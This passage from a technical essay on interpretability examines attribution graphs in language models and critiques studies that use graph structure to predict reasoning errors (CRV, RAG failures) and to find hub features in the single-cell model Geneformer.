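QK attribution also supported the guess about multiple-choice questions. The attention heads that contribute to the answer "B" generally attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by suppressing "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. They could not fully explain how the model identifies 1945 as correct, because error nodes hide some of the inputs.

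Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues traced the "Yes" to a feature for plausible properties of things and the "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features receive strong input from features active on the word "banana", many of which are general features for nouns. These inputs differ slightly between the two prompts, but the differences don't explain the opposite answers.

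The clear difference is in which heads carry the input. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and "discordance heads" do so if they clash. To test this, the researchers amplified one "red" feature and suppressed one "yellow" feature in the query input to these heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The choice between the answers depends on the colour features, but someone reading a graph with frozen attention could easily conclude that the "banana" features decide both answers.

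The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, but that doesn't establish what they do in general. The HeadVis paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, which presents a tool for studying attention heads, notes that a head can behave quite differently on broad data than on a narrow set of prompts.

QK attribution also has a gap, because positions compete for attention and a feature can increase attention to one position by lowering the scores of others. In the invented example, lowering the other two scores by 4 would give "Sally" the same 96% of the attention as raising the score for "Sally" by 4. Kamath and colleagues calculate these negative contributions but have to look for the important ones by hand. The feature pairs also appear in a list next to an edge, so they add nothing to a feature's influence score as Ameisen and colleagues define it.

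Other researchers have tried to make attention itself easier to break down:

- *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaced attention with sparse units called Lorsa and recovered an induction circuit in a two-layer model. The model was too weak to show more interesting behaviour.
- The release notes for OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* date its "complete replacement models", which combine Lorsa with transcoders, to February 2026. These provide the attention nodes that Neuronpedia displays for Qwen3-1.7B.
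- Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, divide the space in which queries and keys meet into a few readable parts. A head attends strongly when a query and a key align in one of them.
- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. Accounting for 90% of an edge then took 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. The simpler explanation applies to the retrained model, though, and the original may work differently.

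### Features that matter by staying inactive

An attribution graph leaves out inactive features, but a feature's inactivity can be the reason for an answer. Ameisen and colleagues found what they call "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which promote declining to answer. Features for well-known people, or for questions with known answers, suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, we would need to know what kept the "can't answer" features inactive.

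Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from its usual inputs and −5 from a feature for a famous person. Its pre-activation is −2, so it is inactive and has no node. The −5 edge is also missing, because edges run only to active features and outputs. The graph therefore underrates both features, since the "can't answer" feature has no score and the famous-person feature's score leaves out its role in preventing a refusal.

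Removing the famous-person feature lets the "can't answer" feature rise to 3, and the model may then decline to answer. Removing or multiplying the "can't answer" feature changes nothing, because its activation is already zero. To test that feature on this prompt, an experimenter has to set it to a positive value, such as the one it has on a prompt the model declines to answer.

Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair mentions someone the model recognises, such as Michael Jordan, and the other mentions an invented person, such as "Michael Batkin". They kept features that were active on at least one of the two, so the comparison includes a "can't answer" feature that is active for Batkin but absent from the Jordan graph.

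Comparing the Jordan and Batkin prompts makes the search much smaller. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, so there are more than 100,000 inactive features for every active one. But the comparison works only if researchers already suspect what is missing, because they have to guess that familiarity matters before replacing Jordan with an unknown name. If the model had also suppressed a feature for questions about a different Michael Jordan, the Batkin prompt would probably not reveal it. The comparison also picks up differences unrelated to refusing, such as basketball features that are active only for Jordan, so researchers still need to test each candidate with an intervention.

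Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph by hand if they have a hypothesis about it. But doing so gives up much of the appeal of attribution graphs, which can reveal mechanisms nobody had thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues list the search for important suppressive edges among the field's open questions, since a graph shows why a model behaved as it did but not why it didn't behave differently.

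### Long chains and missing links

The choice of dictionary can change a feature's score even if the model's computation stays the same. In the Copenhagen analogy, for example, per-layer transcoders give a chain of seven features, while a cross-layer transcoder gives a few features in layer 1.

In a simplified version of the chain, each of the seven features gets 90% of its input from the one before and 10% from an error node. If the last feature has an influence of 0.5, the first has

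0.5 × 0.9⁶ = 0.27

A single cross-layer feature that replaced all seven would score 0.5. The early feature loses almost half its score because the backward walk can end in an error at six points along the chain.

The loss is greater if the dictionary has no feature for one of the steps. If the fourth is missing, the fifth feature gets its input from an error node, and the first three score zero. Ablating the first feature in the original model would still have the same effect, because the gap is only in our description of the model. Ameisen and colleagues call this problem "chain-breaking" and consider the lower risk of it an advantage of cross-layer transcoders.

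The cross-layer graph can underrate features too, because any intermediate steps it leaves out can't receive a score.

How much a cross-layer dictionary helps seems to depend on how researchers train it. On the telephone prompt, Ameisen and colleagues reported a replacement score 0.24 higher with cross-layer transcoders than with per-layer ones. Lindsey and colleagues also found cross-layer transcoders generally better on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but described the per-layer results as not dramatically worse. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared dictionaries on 100 prompts, with 360 active features per token. Its cross-layer TopK dictionary scored only 0.04 higher on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness than the per-layer one. A different cross-layer design, which had fewer active features when in use, scored about the same as the per-layer dictionary on replacement and lowest of all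 on completeness.

### One concept divided among several features

A dictionary can also lower scores by dividing a concept among several features, which researchers call feature splitting. Suppose three features feed the output directly. Feature C represents the concept we care about and has an influence of 0.5, while R has 0.3 and S has 0.2. Now suppose a larger dictionary replaces C with five features that are all active on the prompt and share its effect equally. If we prune by keeping the top-ranked features that make up 80% of the total (ignoring other nodes), we get:

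| Feature | C as one feature | C split into five |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5, kept | 0.1 each, three of the five kept |
| R | 0.3, kept | 0.3, kept |
| S | 0.2, dropped | 0.2, kept |

C falls from first place to last, and pruning removes two-fifths of it. S moves up the ranking and stays in the graph, although its own contribution is the same in both cases.

The scores of 0.1 are correct, since each of the five features supplies a tenth of the output's input and ablating one would remove only that much. But the concept may still be important even if no feature representing it has a high score.

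We can recover the concept's influence by adding the five scores if the features act in parallel. Adding doesn't work if the features form a chain, because a single walk can visit several of them and would be counted each time. Measuring the proportion of random walks that visit at least one feature in the group works for both arrangements, but someone still has to choose the right group, as with supernodes.

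Splitting can also happen across prompts, as Ameisen and colleagues found with "during", where no single feature was active on all twelve prompts. Suppose a different feature is responsible for "during" in each of four kinds of context, with three prompts of each kind. If each feature has an influence of 0.4 on its three prompts, it can rank near the top of those graphs, but it averages only 0.1 over all twelve. A general grammar feature that scores 0.15 on every prompt would rank above all four.

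Smaller dictionaries split concepts less but also capture less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues expect a good solution to need dictionaries that represent concepts at several levels of generality at once. Some researchers have proposed sparse autoencoders with this kind of hierarchy.

Sometimes a specific feature takes over part of a general one's role, which researchers call feature absorption. A dictionary might have one feature for New York, another for Los Angeles, and a third for all other American cities. On a prompt about New York, the third feature is inactive and has no score. The New York feature may also carry the information that New York is an American city, so the missing score doesn't show that the model isn't using that information.

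### A known mechanism in GPT-2

Splitting of this kind shows up when GPT-2 small completes a date range, a task researchers had already studied by other means. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on the model and used it to trace the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. A sensible answer is a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had identified MLP neurons that lower the logits of years before the start date and raise those of later years, across a wide range of start dates.

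Goodfire took the ten most likely answers and selected the 16 features with the strongest direct edges to each. It then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different start years and calculated how strongly each feature promoted every possible end year. Many features fitted the task, but some were very narrow. One contributed only when the start year was 1711, and another only for start years from 1706 to 1714. Neither would contribute if the start year were 1750, so some other feature would have to promote the end years instead.

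By contrast, the feature with the strongest edge to "18" promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the start year. It would therefore support 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Promoting large numbers is a rough rule that often helps, whereas the 2023 neurons adjust to the start year.

Lindsey and colleagues think the narrow features probably result from how sparse transcoders learn to represent computation. If so, GPT-2 may have a single general mechanism for comparing years, which the dictionary splits into many special cases.

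Some highly ranked features looked wrong for the task. The feature ranked sixth of 146 for the answer "20" promoted even numbers after odd ones. It was also active on "and" in "pros and cons", so Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general. Another feature, ranked 14th of 137, promoted end years below about 27 and suppressed later ones, which is the reverse of what a greater-than rule would do.

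That second feature may be more useful than it looks. GPT-2 learned to predict text, and wars in text are usually short. A feature that suppresses late years, together with features that suppress years before 1712, would favour an end date soon after the war began. It is unknown whether the feature does this, because Goodfire calculated contributions from the features' vectors and did not ablate the features.

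Goodfire suggests that combining scores over many prompts might remove the irrelevant features and give a cleaner circuit. But a simple average would make the problem worse for the narrow features. A feature that contributes for only one start year in a hundred would keep a hundredth of its score, even if it determined the answer for that year, while the feature that promotes large numbers after almost any start year would keep most of its score.

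## Graph structure as a sign of reasoning errors

Attribution graphs vary in their number of nodes and in how densely edges connect them. If these properties differ when a model makes a mistake, researchers could use them to detect errors without knowing what any single feature does. Such a correlation would not show that a central feature caused the error, because hard problems might produce both larger graphs and more mistakes.

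### A graph for every step

Researchers at Meta tested whether graph structure predicts errors in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, which they published in October 2025 and revised in February 2026. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), examines problems that a model solves in written steps, known as a chain of thought. The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and it worked on three kinds of problem:

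- arithmetic expressions such as (7*((5+9)+7));
- Boolean expressions, which combine "True" and "False" using "and", "or" and "not";
- GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems in words.

The researchers labeled the steps in each solution as correct or incorrect. For the arithmetic and Boolean problems, a larger model judged each step, and a program checked whether the simplified expression still had the right value. The researchers kept a label only if both methods agreed. For GSM8K, they used the larger model's labels and reviewed some of them manually. They discarded everything after the first wrong step in a solution, because a later step can be a correct calculation on a wrong number.

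They trained a transcoder for each layer, with 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active on a token. They then used the circuit-tracer library to build a graph at the last token of every step, pruned it to about 80% of its influence, and computed three groups of measures:

- **Global:** the number of active features, the number of nodes left after pruning, the probability of the most likely next token, and the entropy of the output, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens.
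- **Influence and activation:** the mean influence of the nodes, the influence of error nodes, the mean, maximum and spread of feature activations, and the number of active features in each layer.
- **Topology:** the number and weights of the edges, density (the fraction of possible edges that exist), the mean and maximum of degree and betweenness, the number of disconnected pieces, and path lengths.

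A classifier used these numbers to estimate whether the step was wrong. It consisted of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the mistakes of the trees before it. Its input did not include the text or the features' labels. For example, it included the highest betweenness in a graph, but not which feature had it.

### Good rankings and many false alarms

The main measure of success was AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing scores 50. The researchers compared CRV with ten other methods, some based on the model's output probabilities and others on its internal activations:

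| Task | Steps | Wrong steps | AUROC of CRV | AUROC of best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.47 | 76.45 |
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.87 | 58.81 |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.17 | 62.55 |

On every task, the best baseline used only the model's output. CRV beats that baseline by a wide margin on arithmetic and Boolean expressions, but by less than 8 points on the word problems, which are the closest of the three tasks to ordinary use.

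A high AUROC doesn't mean that most of the steps the classifier flags are wrong. That proportion is called precision:

precision = wrong steps flagged / all steps flagged

When errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber them even if only a small fraction of the correct steps are flagged. On Boolean expressions, CRV had to flag 79% of the correct steps to catch 95% of the errors. At that rate, in 100,000 steps with 200 errors, it would catch 190 errors and raise about 79,000 false alarms, a precision of 0.24%. On arithmetic, catching 95% of the errors meant flagging 37% of the correct steps. In the same example, that rate would still produce about 37,000 false alarms and a precision of only 0.5%.

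CRV's average precision over all possible thresholds (AUPR) was 0.97% on Boolean expressions. This is poor for practical use, but about four times the 0.25% of a dummy classifier that ignores the graphs. On arithmetic, CRV reached 28.92% against the dummy's 1.20%, and on GSM8K word problems 14.3% against 6.46%. Relative to the dummy classifier, graph structure added more information on Boolean expressions than on word problems, although precision was far lower on Boolean expressions.

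The Boolean result also depends on very few errors. The researchers tested the classifier on a fifth of the data, which would include only about 50 wrong Boolean steps. With so few errors, the choice of classifier matters a lot. A random forest, which averages many independent decision trees, had an AUPR of 4.49% on the same measures but an AUROC of only 61.71.

Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, reused the labels but left out the Boolean problems, which had too few errors for a useful comparison. They aimed to keep the correct beginning of a solution and discard the rest. They found that a method with a higher AUROC sometimes kept less of the solution at the same level of risk. This can happen because one false alarm near the start cuts off every correct step after it, while AUROC treats all false alarms alike.

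CRV also requires a lot of computation, since it needs trained transcoders and a new graph for each step. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* presents it as a research tool rather than a practical checker.

### Which measures carry the signal

To see which measures matter, the researchers repeated the arithmetic test without one group at a time:

| Measures used | AUROC | Correct steps flagged to catch 95% of errors |
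|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 92.47 | 37.1% |
| Without influence and activation | 88.31 | 49.1% |
| Without global measures | 89.62 | 44.5% |
| Without topology | 90.89 | 39.2% |

Influence and activation contributed most, and topology least. The topology group includes degree and betweenness, the measures meant to identify hubs, yet removing it worsened the result by only 1.6 points. But the groups overlap, since a graph with more nodes usually has more edges. Removing one group may change little because another carries the same information, just as ablating a feature may change little if it has a backup. The test shows that topology added little to the other measures on arithmetic, but topology might still predict errors well by itself.

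The probability of the top token and the entropy are global measures, but they describe the model's output rather than the graph. They can't explain most of CRV's success, however, because each had an AUROC of only about 60 to 62 on arithmetic when used alone.

The number of active features is a more serious complication because it may mostly measure the length of the text. Each token can add up to 4,096 active features, 128 in each of 32 layers. The paper plots this number as one of five measures to show how graphs for right and wrong GSM8K steps differ.

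Length is related to errors because harder problems tend to have longer texts. The model's final answers were correct for 94.8% of arithmetic expressions with three operators but only 52.8% of those with ten. CRV still outperformed the baselines when expressions with five, seven and ten operators were tested separately, so expression size can't be the whole explanation. A step's position could still matter, since a wrong step is always the last one kept from its solution.

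Cheung and colleagues included a baseline that predicts errors from surface features of a step, such as its position, length and punctuation. It worked well enough for them to conclude that the data contain "exploitable regularities". A separately trained checker of mathematical reasoning did substantially better even after they adjusted for these features, so the labels reflect more than surface patterns. The CRV experiments had no equivalent baseline. The closest was a classifier that used the average of the model's internal vectors over a step, and averaging discards most information about length.

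When all the measures were reduced to two dimensions, the graphs of wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside the wider range of graphs of correct steps. Some regions contained only correct steps. A graph in one of these regions is good evidence that a step is correct, but a graph that resembles those of wrong steps is weaker evidence of an error, because many correct steps have similar graphs.

### Patterns that don't transfer between tasks

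If reasoning errors had a common structure, a classifier trained on one task should recognise errors in another. CRV mostly failed this test. The table gives its AUROC for each combination of training and test data:

| Training data | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on Boolean | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.47 | 61.58 | 57.04 |
| Boolean | 69.59 | 75.87 | 44.37 |
| GSM8K | 55.11 | 45.77 | 70.17 |
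| All three | 90.51 | 65.18 | 70.62 |

Some information carried over between arithmetic and Boolean expressions, which have similar formats. Classifiers trained on Boolean expressions and tested on word problems, or the reverse, scored below 50, slightly worse than guessing. Only the classifier trained on arithmetic and tested on Boolean expressions beat the best baseline on an unfamiliar task, scoring 61.58 against 58.81.

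Training a single classifier on all three tasks restored most of the performance on arithmetic and all of it on GSM8K. On Boolean expressions, it remained more than 10 points below the specialised classifier.

The researchers conclude that failures in different kinds of reasoning produce different computational patterns. This is plausible, but ordinary differences between the tasks could also explain why a classifier trained on one task fails on another. Suppose wrong arithmetic steps tend to have more than 300 nodes in their pruned graphs, while a typical word-problem step has 500 whether or not it is correct. A classifier that learned the arithmetic threshold would flag nearly every word-problem step. The failure to transfer does show that no single value of density or betweenness marks a graph as faulty across these tasks.

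### When retrieved documents don't help

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of error in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. The model can still answer incorrectly when the documents contain the answer. The study compared attribution graphs for LLaMA-3 8B Instruct on three sets of questions that require facts from several passages, using 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers for each set. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct.

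Their graphs differ from those in circuit tracing because each node represents all the transcoder features at one token and layer, rather than a single feature. They first calculated contributions between individual features, then added together the features at the same token and layer.

They compared six measures, and the differences had the same direction in all three sets:

| Measure | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
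|---|---|---|
| Longest path along the arrows | longer | shorter |
| Average degree | higher | lower |
| Density | higher | lower |
| Groups of three nodes with no edges between them | fewer | more |
| Groups of three in which two nodes feed the third | more | fewer |
| Highest PageRank of any node | lower | higher |

Guo and colleagues conclude that correct answers come from deeper and better connected computation, and that a few nodes dominate in incorrect ones. A second model, Qwen-3 8B, showed similar differences.

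The six measures aren't six independent pieces of evidence, because several depend on the number of edges. For a graph with V nodes and E edges,

average degree = 2E / V

density = E / (V · (V − 1))

Suppose a graph has 100 nodes and 495 randomly placed edges. Its average degree is 9.9, its density is 0.05, and about 73% of its groups of three nodes have no edges between them. Doubling the number of edges doubles the average degree and density, and lowers the share of unconnected groups to about 51%. Groups in which two nodes feed a third become more common, and the longest path is likely to grow. A difference in the number of edges alone could therefore account for most of the differences between correct and incorrect answers in the table.

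The PageRank result comes closest to a claim about hubs. But if PageRank follows the arrows forward, rather than backward like the influence score, a node near the end of the computation could have a high PageRank because it collects information from the whole prompt, even if it contributes little to the answer.

Guo and colleagues then trained a neural network to classify the graphs, using half the examples for training and validation and the rest for testing. Its accuracy was on average 11.53% better than a baseline in which LLaMA-3 judged whether its own answer was correct. This supports the idea that the graphs contain information about errors, but the comparison is weaker than CRV's because it includes no classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The test also avoids the problem of rare errors, since half of its answers were wrong by design.

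Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, found a much weaker pattern in Gemma 3-4B when it answered questions about images. They compared 50 correct answers with 100 hallucinated ones. The average path had 3.14 nodes for correct answers and 3.13 for hallucinations, so depth barely distinguished them. Hallucinated answers depended slightly more on the single most active feature, which accounted for 5.3% of total activation, compared with 5.0% for correct answers. A classifier using five such measures had an AUROC of 68, on the scale used above, while random guessing scored 55 in their test.

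This doesn't directly contradict the finding about longer paths. Guo and colleagues measured the longest path rather than the average one, and the tasks and models were different. But it gives little reason to expect that deep graphs generally indicate correct answers.

### Whether a central feature caused the error

Most of this evidence can't show what caused an error. An attribution graph explains how the model predicts the next token, and CRV normally builds the graph after the model has finished a step. If the step ends with a wrong number, the graph explains the prediction of the token after that number, so a central feature may be a response to the mistake rather than its cause.

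The researchers also built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model wrote the step they wanted to check. The AUROC fell from 92.47 to 85.95 on arithmetic and from 75.87 to 68.66 on Boolean expressions, but stayed at about 70 on GSM8K. The graphs can therefore give some warning of an error, though they may do so by reflecting how difficult the problem is. Even these graphs explain only the first token of the new step, which may come well before the mistake.

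Two interventions on single features give stronger evidence about causes. In one, the model was evaluating (7*((5+9)+7)). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, and reached 105 instead of 147. CRV flagged the multiplication step, and the classifier's most important measures pointed to an unusually high activation in a late layer. The researchers found a very active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero and ran the step again, the model added 14 and 7 first and got the right answer.

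In the other case, the model had to evaluate (-(5+(4*9))). It calculated 41 correctly but then subtracted 41 from −1, which gave −42. The researchers suspected that the model had failed to treat the minus sign as multiplication by −1. They amplified a multiplication feature just before the faulty step, and the model answered −41.

The researchers chose both features for their activation and apparent meaning, not for their centrality. The feature they set to zero was in the last layer, so it could affect the output only directly and could not be a hub through which other features act. In the minus-sign case, the suspected problem was that a feature was not active enough, which a search for highly central features would probably miss.

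Both interventions show that a multiplication feature can change which operation the model performs. They are weaker evidence that the feature caused the original mistake, because suppressing multiplication makes addition more likely whatever led the model to multiply too early, and addition was the correct next operation in this expression. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* describes the result as a proof of concept. It reports no success rate over a larger set of errors and no comparison with other equally active features.

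Guo and colleagues also intervened, but on attention rather than nodes. Their graphs suggested that wrong answers resulted from too little early processing of the question and too much reliance on the retrieved text. In the lower layers, they multiplied attention between question tokens by 1.5 and attention to the retrieved text by 0.5. In higher layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the generated answer by 1.5. Accuracy on 667 questions with a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, about 34 more correct answers.

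This supports their explanation at the level of whole groups of tokens, although the improvement could have come from any of the three changes. Neither they nor the Meta researchers report removing the dominant nodes from the graphs of wrong answers and checking whether this corrects more answers than removing less central nodes. The evidence therefore supports using a graph's overall shape to predict errors, but not attributing an error to the graph's most central feature.

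## Unlabelled hubs in Geneformer, a model of single cells

Nearly half the features in Geneformer, a model of single cells, have no biological label. Kendiukhov ablated almost every feature in one layer and counted how many features in later layers changed. Eight of the 20 features with the most connections were unlabelled. He concludes that researchers who study only labelled features may miss the most important ones.

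### From a cell to a list of genes

Geneformer takes as input a list of the genes active in a cell, ordered by how active they are, with each gene as a token. It learned by predicting genes in such lists. Kendiukhov's preprints give its training data as about 30 million cells in one place and about 100 million in another. His experiments mostly used cells from K562, a leukaemia cell line, with about 2,000 genes listed for each cell.

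He trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,608 features for each layer, numbered from 0 to 17. Each autoencoder keeps only the 32 most active features at each gene's position and sets the rest to zero. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* labels a feature by taking the 20 genes on which it is most active and testing whether they overlap with known gene sets more than chance would predict. For example, one feature in layer 0 is labelled "cell cycle" because it is most active on CDK1, CDC20 and other genes involved in cell division. In layer 5, 52.1% of features match at least one known gene set.

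The atlas also tested whether unlabelled features could be labelled from the features they are active with. In the four layers it examined, 95% to 98.5% of unlabelled features belong to a group of co-active features that includes labelled ones. This is weak evidence, as the atlas acknowledges, because each layer has only 6 to 12 groups and they cover nearly all its features, so almost any feature would share a group with labelled ones.

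### Ablating a whole layer

Kendiukhov traced the 4,065 features in layer 5 that were active on at least one position in a thousand. He ablated each one in 20 cells, measured the change in every dictionary feature at layers 6, 11 and 17, and calculated Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size:

d = average change / standard deviation

He counted an edge if d was above 0.5 or below −0.5 and the change was in the same direction in more than 70% of cells. The experiment took 17.7 hours on a laptop and found 1,393,850 edges. The median feature had 284 edges and the mean was 343. Eight features had none, 759 had more than 500, and 72 had more than 1,000. The top feature, labelled "negative regulation of gene expression", had 2,138 edges, and the third, which has no label, had 1,951.

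Kendiukhov compares this distribution to scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have a very large share of the connections, and describes the hubs as likely bottlenecks. The inequality is moderate, however. The top feature has about 7.5 times as many edges as the median one. Based on the published counts, the 72 features with more than 1,000 edges, 1.8% of all features, have between 6% and 7.3% of the edges.

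### Are hubs harder to label?

Eight of the 20 hubs (40%) are unlabelled, compared with 46.2% of all the features traced. A random selection of 20 traced features would contain about nine unlabelled ones on average, and eight or more 78% of the time. Unlabelled features are therefore no more common among the hubs than elsewhere. Kendiukhov also compared the top 20 and top 100 hubs with the whole layer and found no significant difference in the proportion with labels.

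In his conclusion he goes further and describes the graph as "dominated by unannotated hub features", but twelve of the top 20 hubs have labels, and the eight without them account for 0.9% of all edges.

The point about annotation bias is still valid, because a researcher who traced only labelled features would miss eight of the top 20 hubs. However, that researcher would miss a similar proportion of the features with few connections, since a label doesn't predict how many connections a feature has.

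The preprint also reports that tracing every feature gave 27 times as many edges as an earlier study of 30 well-labelled features. That earlier study is Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*. Its figure of 52,116 edges belongs to 120 features in four layers, not 30 in one, and its totals for the separate layers add up to 164,872. For layer 5 alone, the comparison is:

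| | Earlier study | Exhaustive study |
|---|---|---|
| Features traced | 30 | 4,065 |
| Cells per feature | 200 | 20 |
| Later layers measured | 12 | 3 |
| Edges | 41,684 | 1,393,850 |
| Edges per feature per later layer | 116 | 114 |

The last row shows that the well-labelled features had about as many connections as the rest. The counts are also similar layer by layer, with 191 edges per feature against 171 at layer 6, and 62 against 63 at layer 17. The larger total comes from tracing more features, not from unlabelled features being better connected.

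It also suggests that using only 20 cells did not distort the counts much, although it could have. If a later feature's changes were normally distributed and averaged zero over many cells, a sample of 20 would still put d beyond 0.5 about 4% of the time. With nearly 14,000 later features to test, each ablation would give about 500 chance results, before the direction requirement removed some of them.

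### What an edge measures

Edges in this graph differ from those in an attribution graph because they come from ablations in the original model, without frozen attention, and so include effects that attribution graphs leave out. The effect an edge represents can also pass through any number of intermediate features. But counting edges ignores the size of each effect, so a feature that slightly changes 2,000 others ranks above one that changes 200 others a lot.

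Using Cohen's d makes this problem worse. According to Kendiukhov's earlier study, the program stores only the mean and variance of the changes, which implies that d divides by the spread of the changes rather than the spread of the feature's normal activity. If so, d mostly measures how consistent the changes are. Suppose an ablation lowers a later feature by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Then d is −2, which counts as a strong edge, even if the feature's usual activation is 5. If another ablation lowers a feature by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, d is −0.4 and there is no edge.

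How often a feature is active probably matters too. Removing a feature has no effect in cells where it is inactive, so a feature active in only half the cells can't meet the requirement for consistent direction. The preprint doesn't report how often the hubs are active, and some may simply be common features. The dictionary can also create edges because it keeps exactly 32 features at each position. When one feature drops out of the top 32, another takes its place and counts as changed.

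The counts also depend on which cells are used. With one set of dictionaries, layer 0 features had on average 236 edges to layer 5 in K562 cells but only 75 in a mixture of immune, kidney and lung cells.

Most importantly, the number of edges doesn't measure any change in the model's output. The atlas measured outputs when it ablated 50 features in layer 11, one at a time. The median feature changed the logits of genes in its own annotated set 2.36 times as much as those of other genes, and for the most specific feature the ratio was 114.5. All 50 features had labels, since the test uses a feature's label to determine which genes to compare with the rest.

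Kendiukhov also tested 14 features whose activity rises as immune cells mature, half of which have no label. He took immature cells, multiplied each feature's activation by 5, and measured whether the model's predictions moved towards the gene activity of mature cells. The three features in the last layer, two of them unlabelled, moved the predictions in that direction in every cell tested. Across all 14, the average size of the shift was 0.00134 for unlabelled features and 0.00139 for labelled ones, on a scale based on cosine similarity.

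These shifts are tiny, and Kendiukhov questions whether they have any biological significance. Still, they suggest that unlabelled features can affect the output about as much as labelled ones. They are weaker evidence about hubs, because he didn't choose the features for their connections. Neither of the two features from layer 5 is among the top 20 hubs, but one of them produced the second-largest shift.

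### Early broadcasters and late collectors

The earlier study traced 30 well-labelled features from each of four layers and found two kinds of hub. Some features in layer 0 affect thousands of later features. The most connected, labelled "Golgi organization" after the part of the cell that packages proteins, had 8,028 outgoing edges. Some features in layer 16 receive edges from many of the 120 traced features, up to 93. Kendiukhov describes layer 0 features as broadcasters and layer 16 as a layer where different computations come together.

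The design of the experiment favours this pattern. A feature in layer 0 has 17 later layers to affect, while one in layer 15 has two. Dividing by the number of later layers reverses much of the ranking:

| Layer of the ablated features | Later layers | Edges per feature | Edges per feature per later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 2,459 | 145 |
| 5 | 12 | 1,389 | 116 |
| 11 | 6 | 1,033 | 172 |
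| 15 | 2 | 615 | 307 |

Layer 15 features affect about twice as many features in each later layer as layer 0 features do. Part of the reason is distance, since effects weaken over many layers. But over the short distance measured, the number of edges per layer 15 feature rises, from 279 at layer 16 to 336 at layer 17.

The same limit applies to the collectors. A feature in layer 3 can receive edges only from the 30 features traced in layer 0, so it could never have 93 incoming edges. Only features in layers 16 and 17 come after all 120 traced features.

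In scGPT, a 12-layer model of single cells that takes gene activity levels rather than a ranking, the best-connected features were in the middle layers. Those traced in layer 4 averaged 198 edges per later layer, compared with 154 for layer 0 and 149 for layer 8. One layer 4 feature, for processing the RNA of ribosomes, affected 6,494 later features, or about 45% of those it could have reached, compared with about 10% for Geneformer's "Golgi organization" feature.

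About 80% of the edges in Geneformer are negative, meaning that the later feature becomes less active when the earlier one is removed. Kendiukhov calls these edges inhibitory, but they show the opposite of inhibition in the usual sense, because the earlier feature was supporting the later one.

### Combined ablations and redundancy

Whether a hub is essential depends partly on whether other features can replace it. Kendiukhov tested how the effects of features combine by removing three at a time, in eight groups with 200 cells each. He measured the effect on features in layer 17 and calculated

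R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

where d_ABC is the effect of removing all three features and the other terms are the effects of removing each alone. A value of 1 means that the effects simply add up. Groups from the same biological pathway averaged 0.59. For pairs he gives a value of 0.74, which he takes from his earlier study, although the version of that study cited above lists removing two features at once as unexplored. The pairs within the eight groups gave similar values, from 0.72 to 0.78.

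Kendiukhov interprets these low ratios as redundancy, with several features carrying copies of the same information. But backups would produce the reverse. Suppose two features A and B support a later feature with an activation of 4:

| How A and B support the later feature | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 4 |
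| Both are needed | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If either of two features is enough, the loss from removing both is greater than the sum of the separate losses, but if both are needed, it is only half that sum. A ratio of combined loss to summed losses below 1 therefore fits features that depend on each other better than it fits backups. Each of Kendiukhov's groups contains features from layers 0, 5 and 11, which could easily be successive steps in a chain, where every step is essential and removing the first already causes most of the loss.

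For the same reason, the experiment can't rule out steps that need several features at once. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has no such steps, because the combined effect exceeded the sum for only 7 of 5,000 later features. But the last row of the table shows that such a step would make the combined effect smaller than the sum.

The ratios may not show any interaction at all. If d divides by the spread of the changes, it doesn't add up even when the changes themselves do. Suppose removing each of three features causes a change with the same average μ and standard deviation σ, and these changes vary independently between cells. If they add up exactly, the combined change has an average of 3μ but a standard deviation of only √3·σ, so

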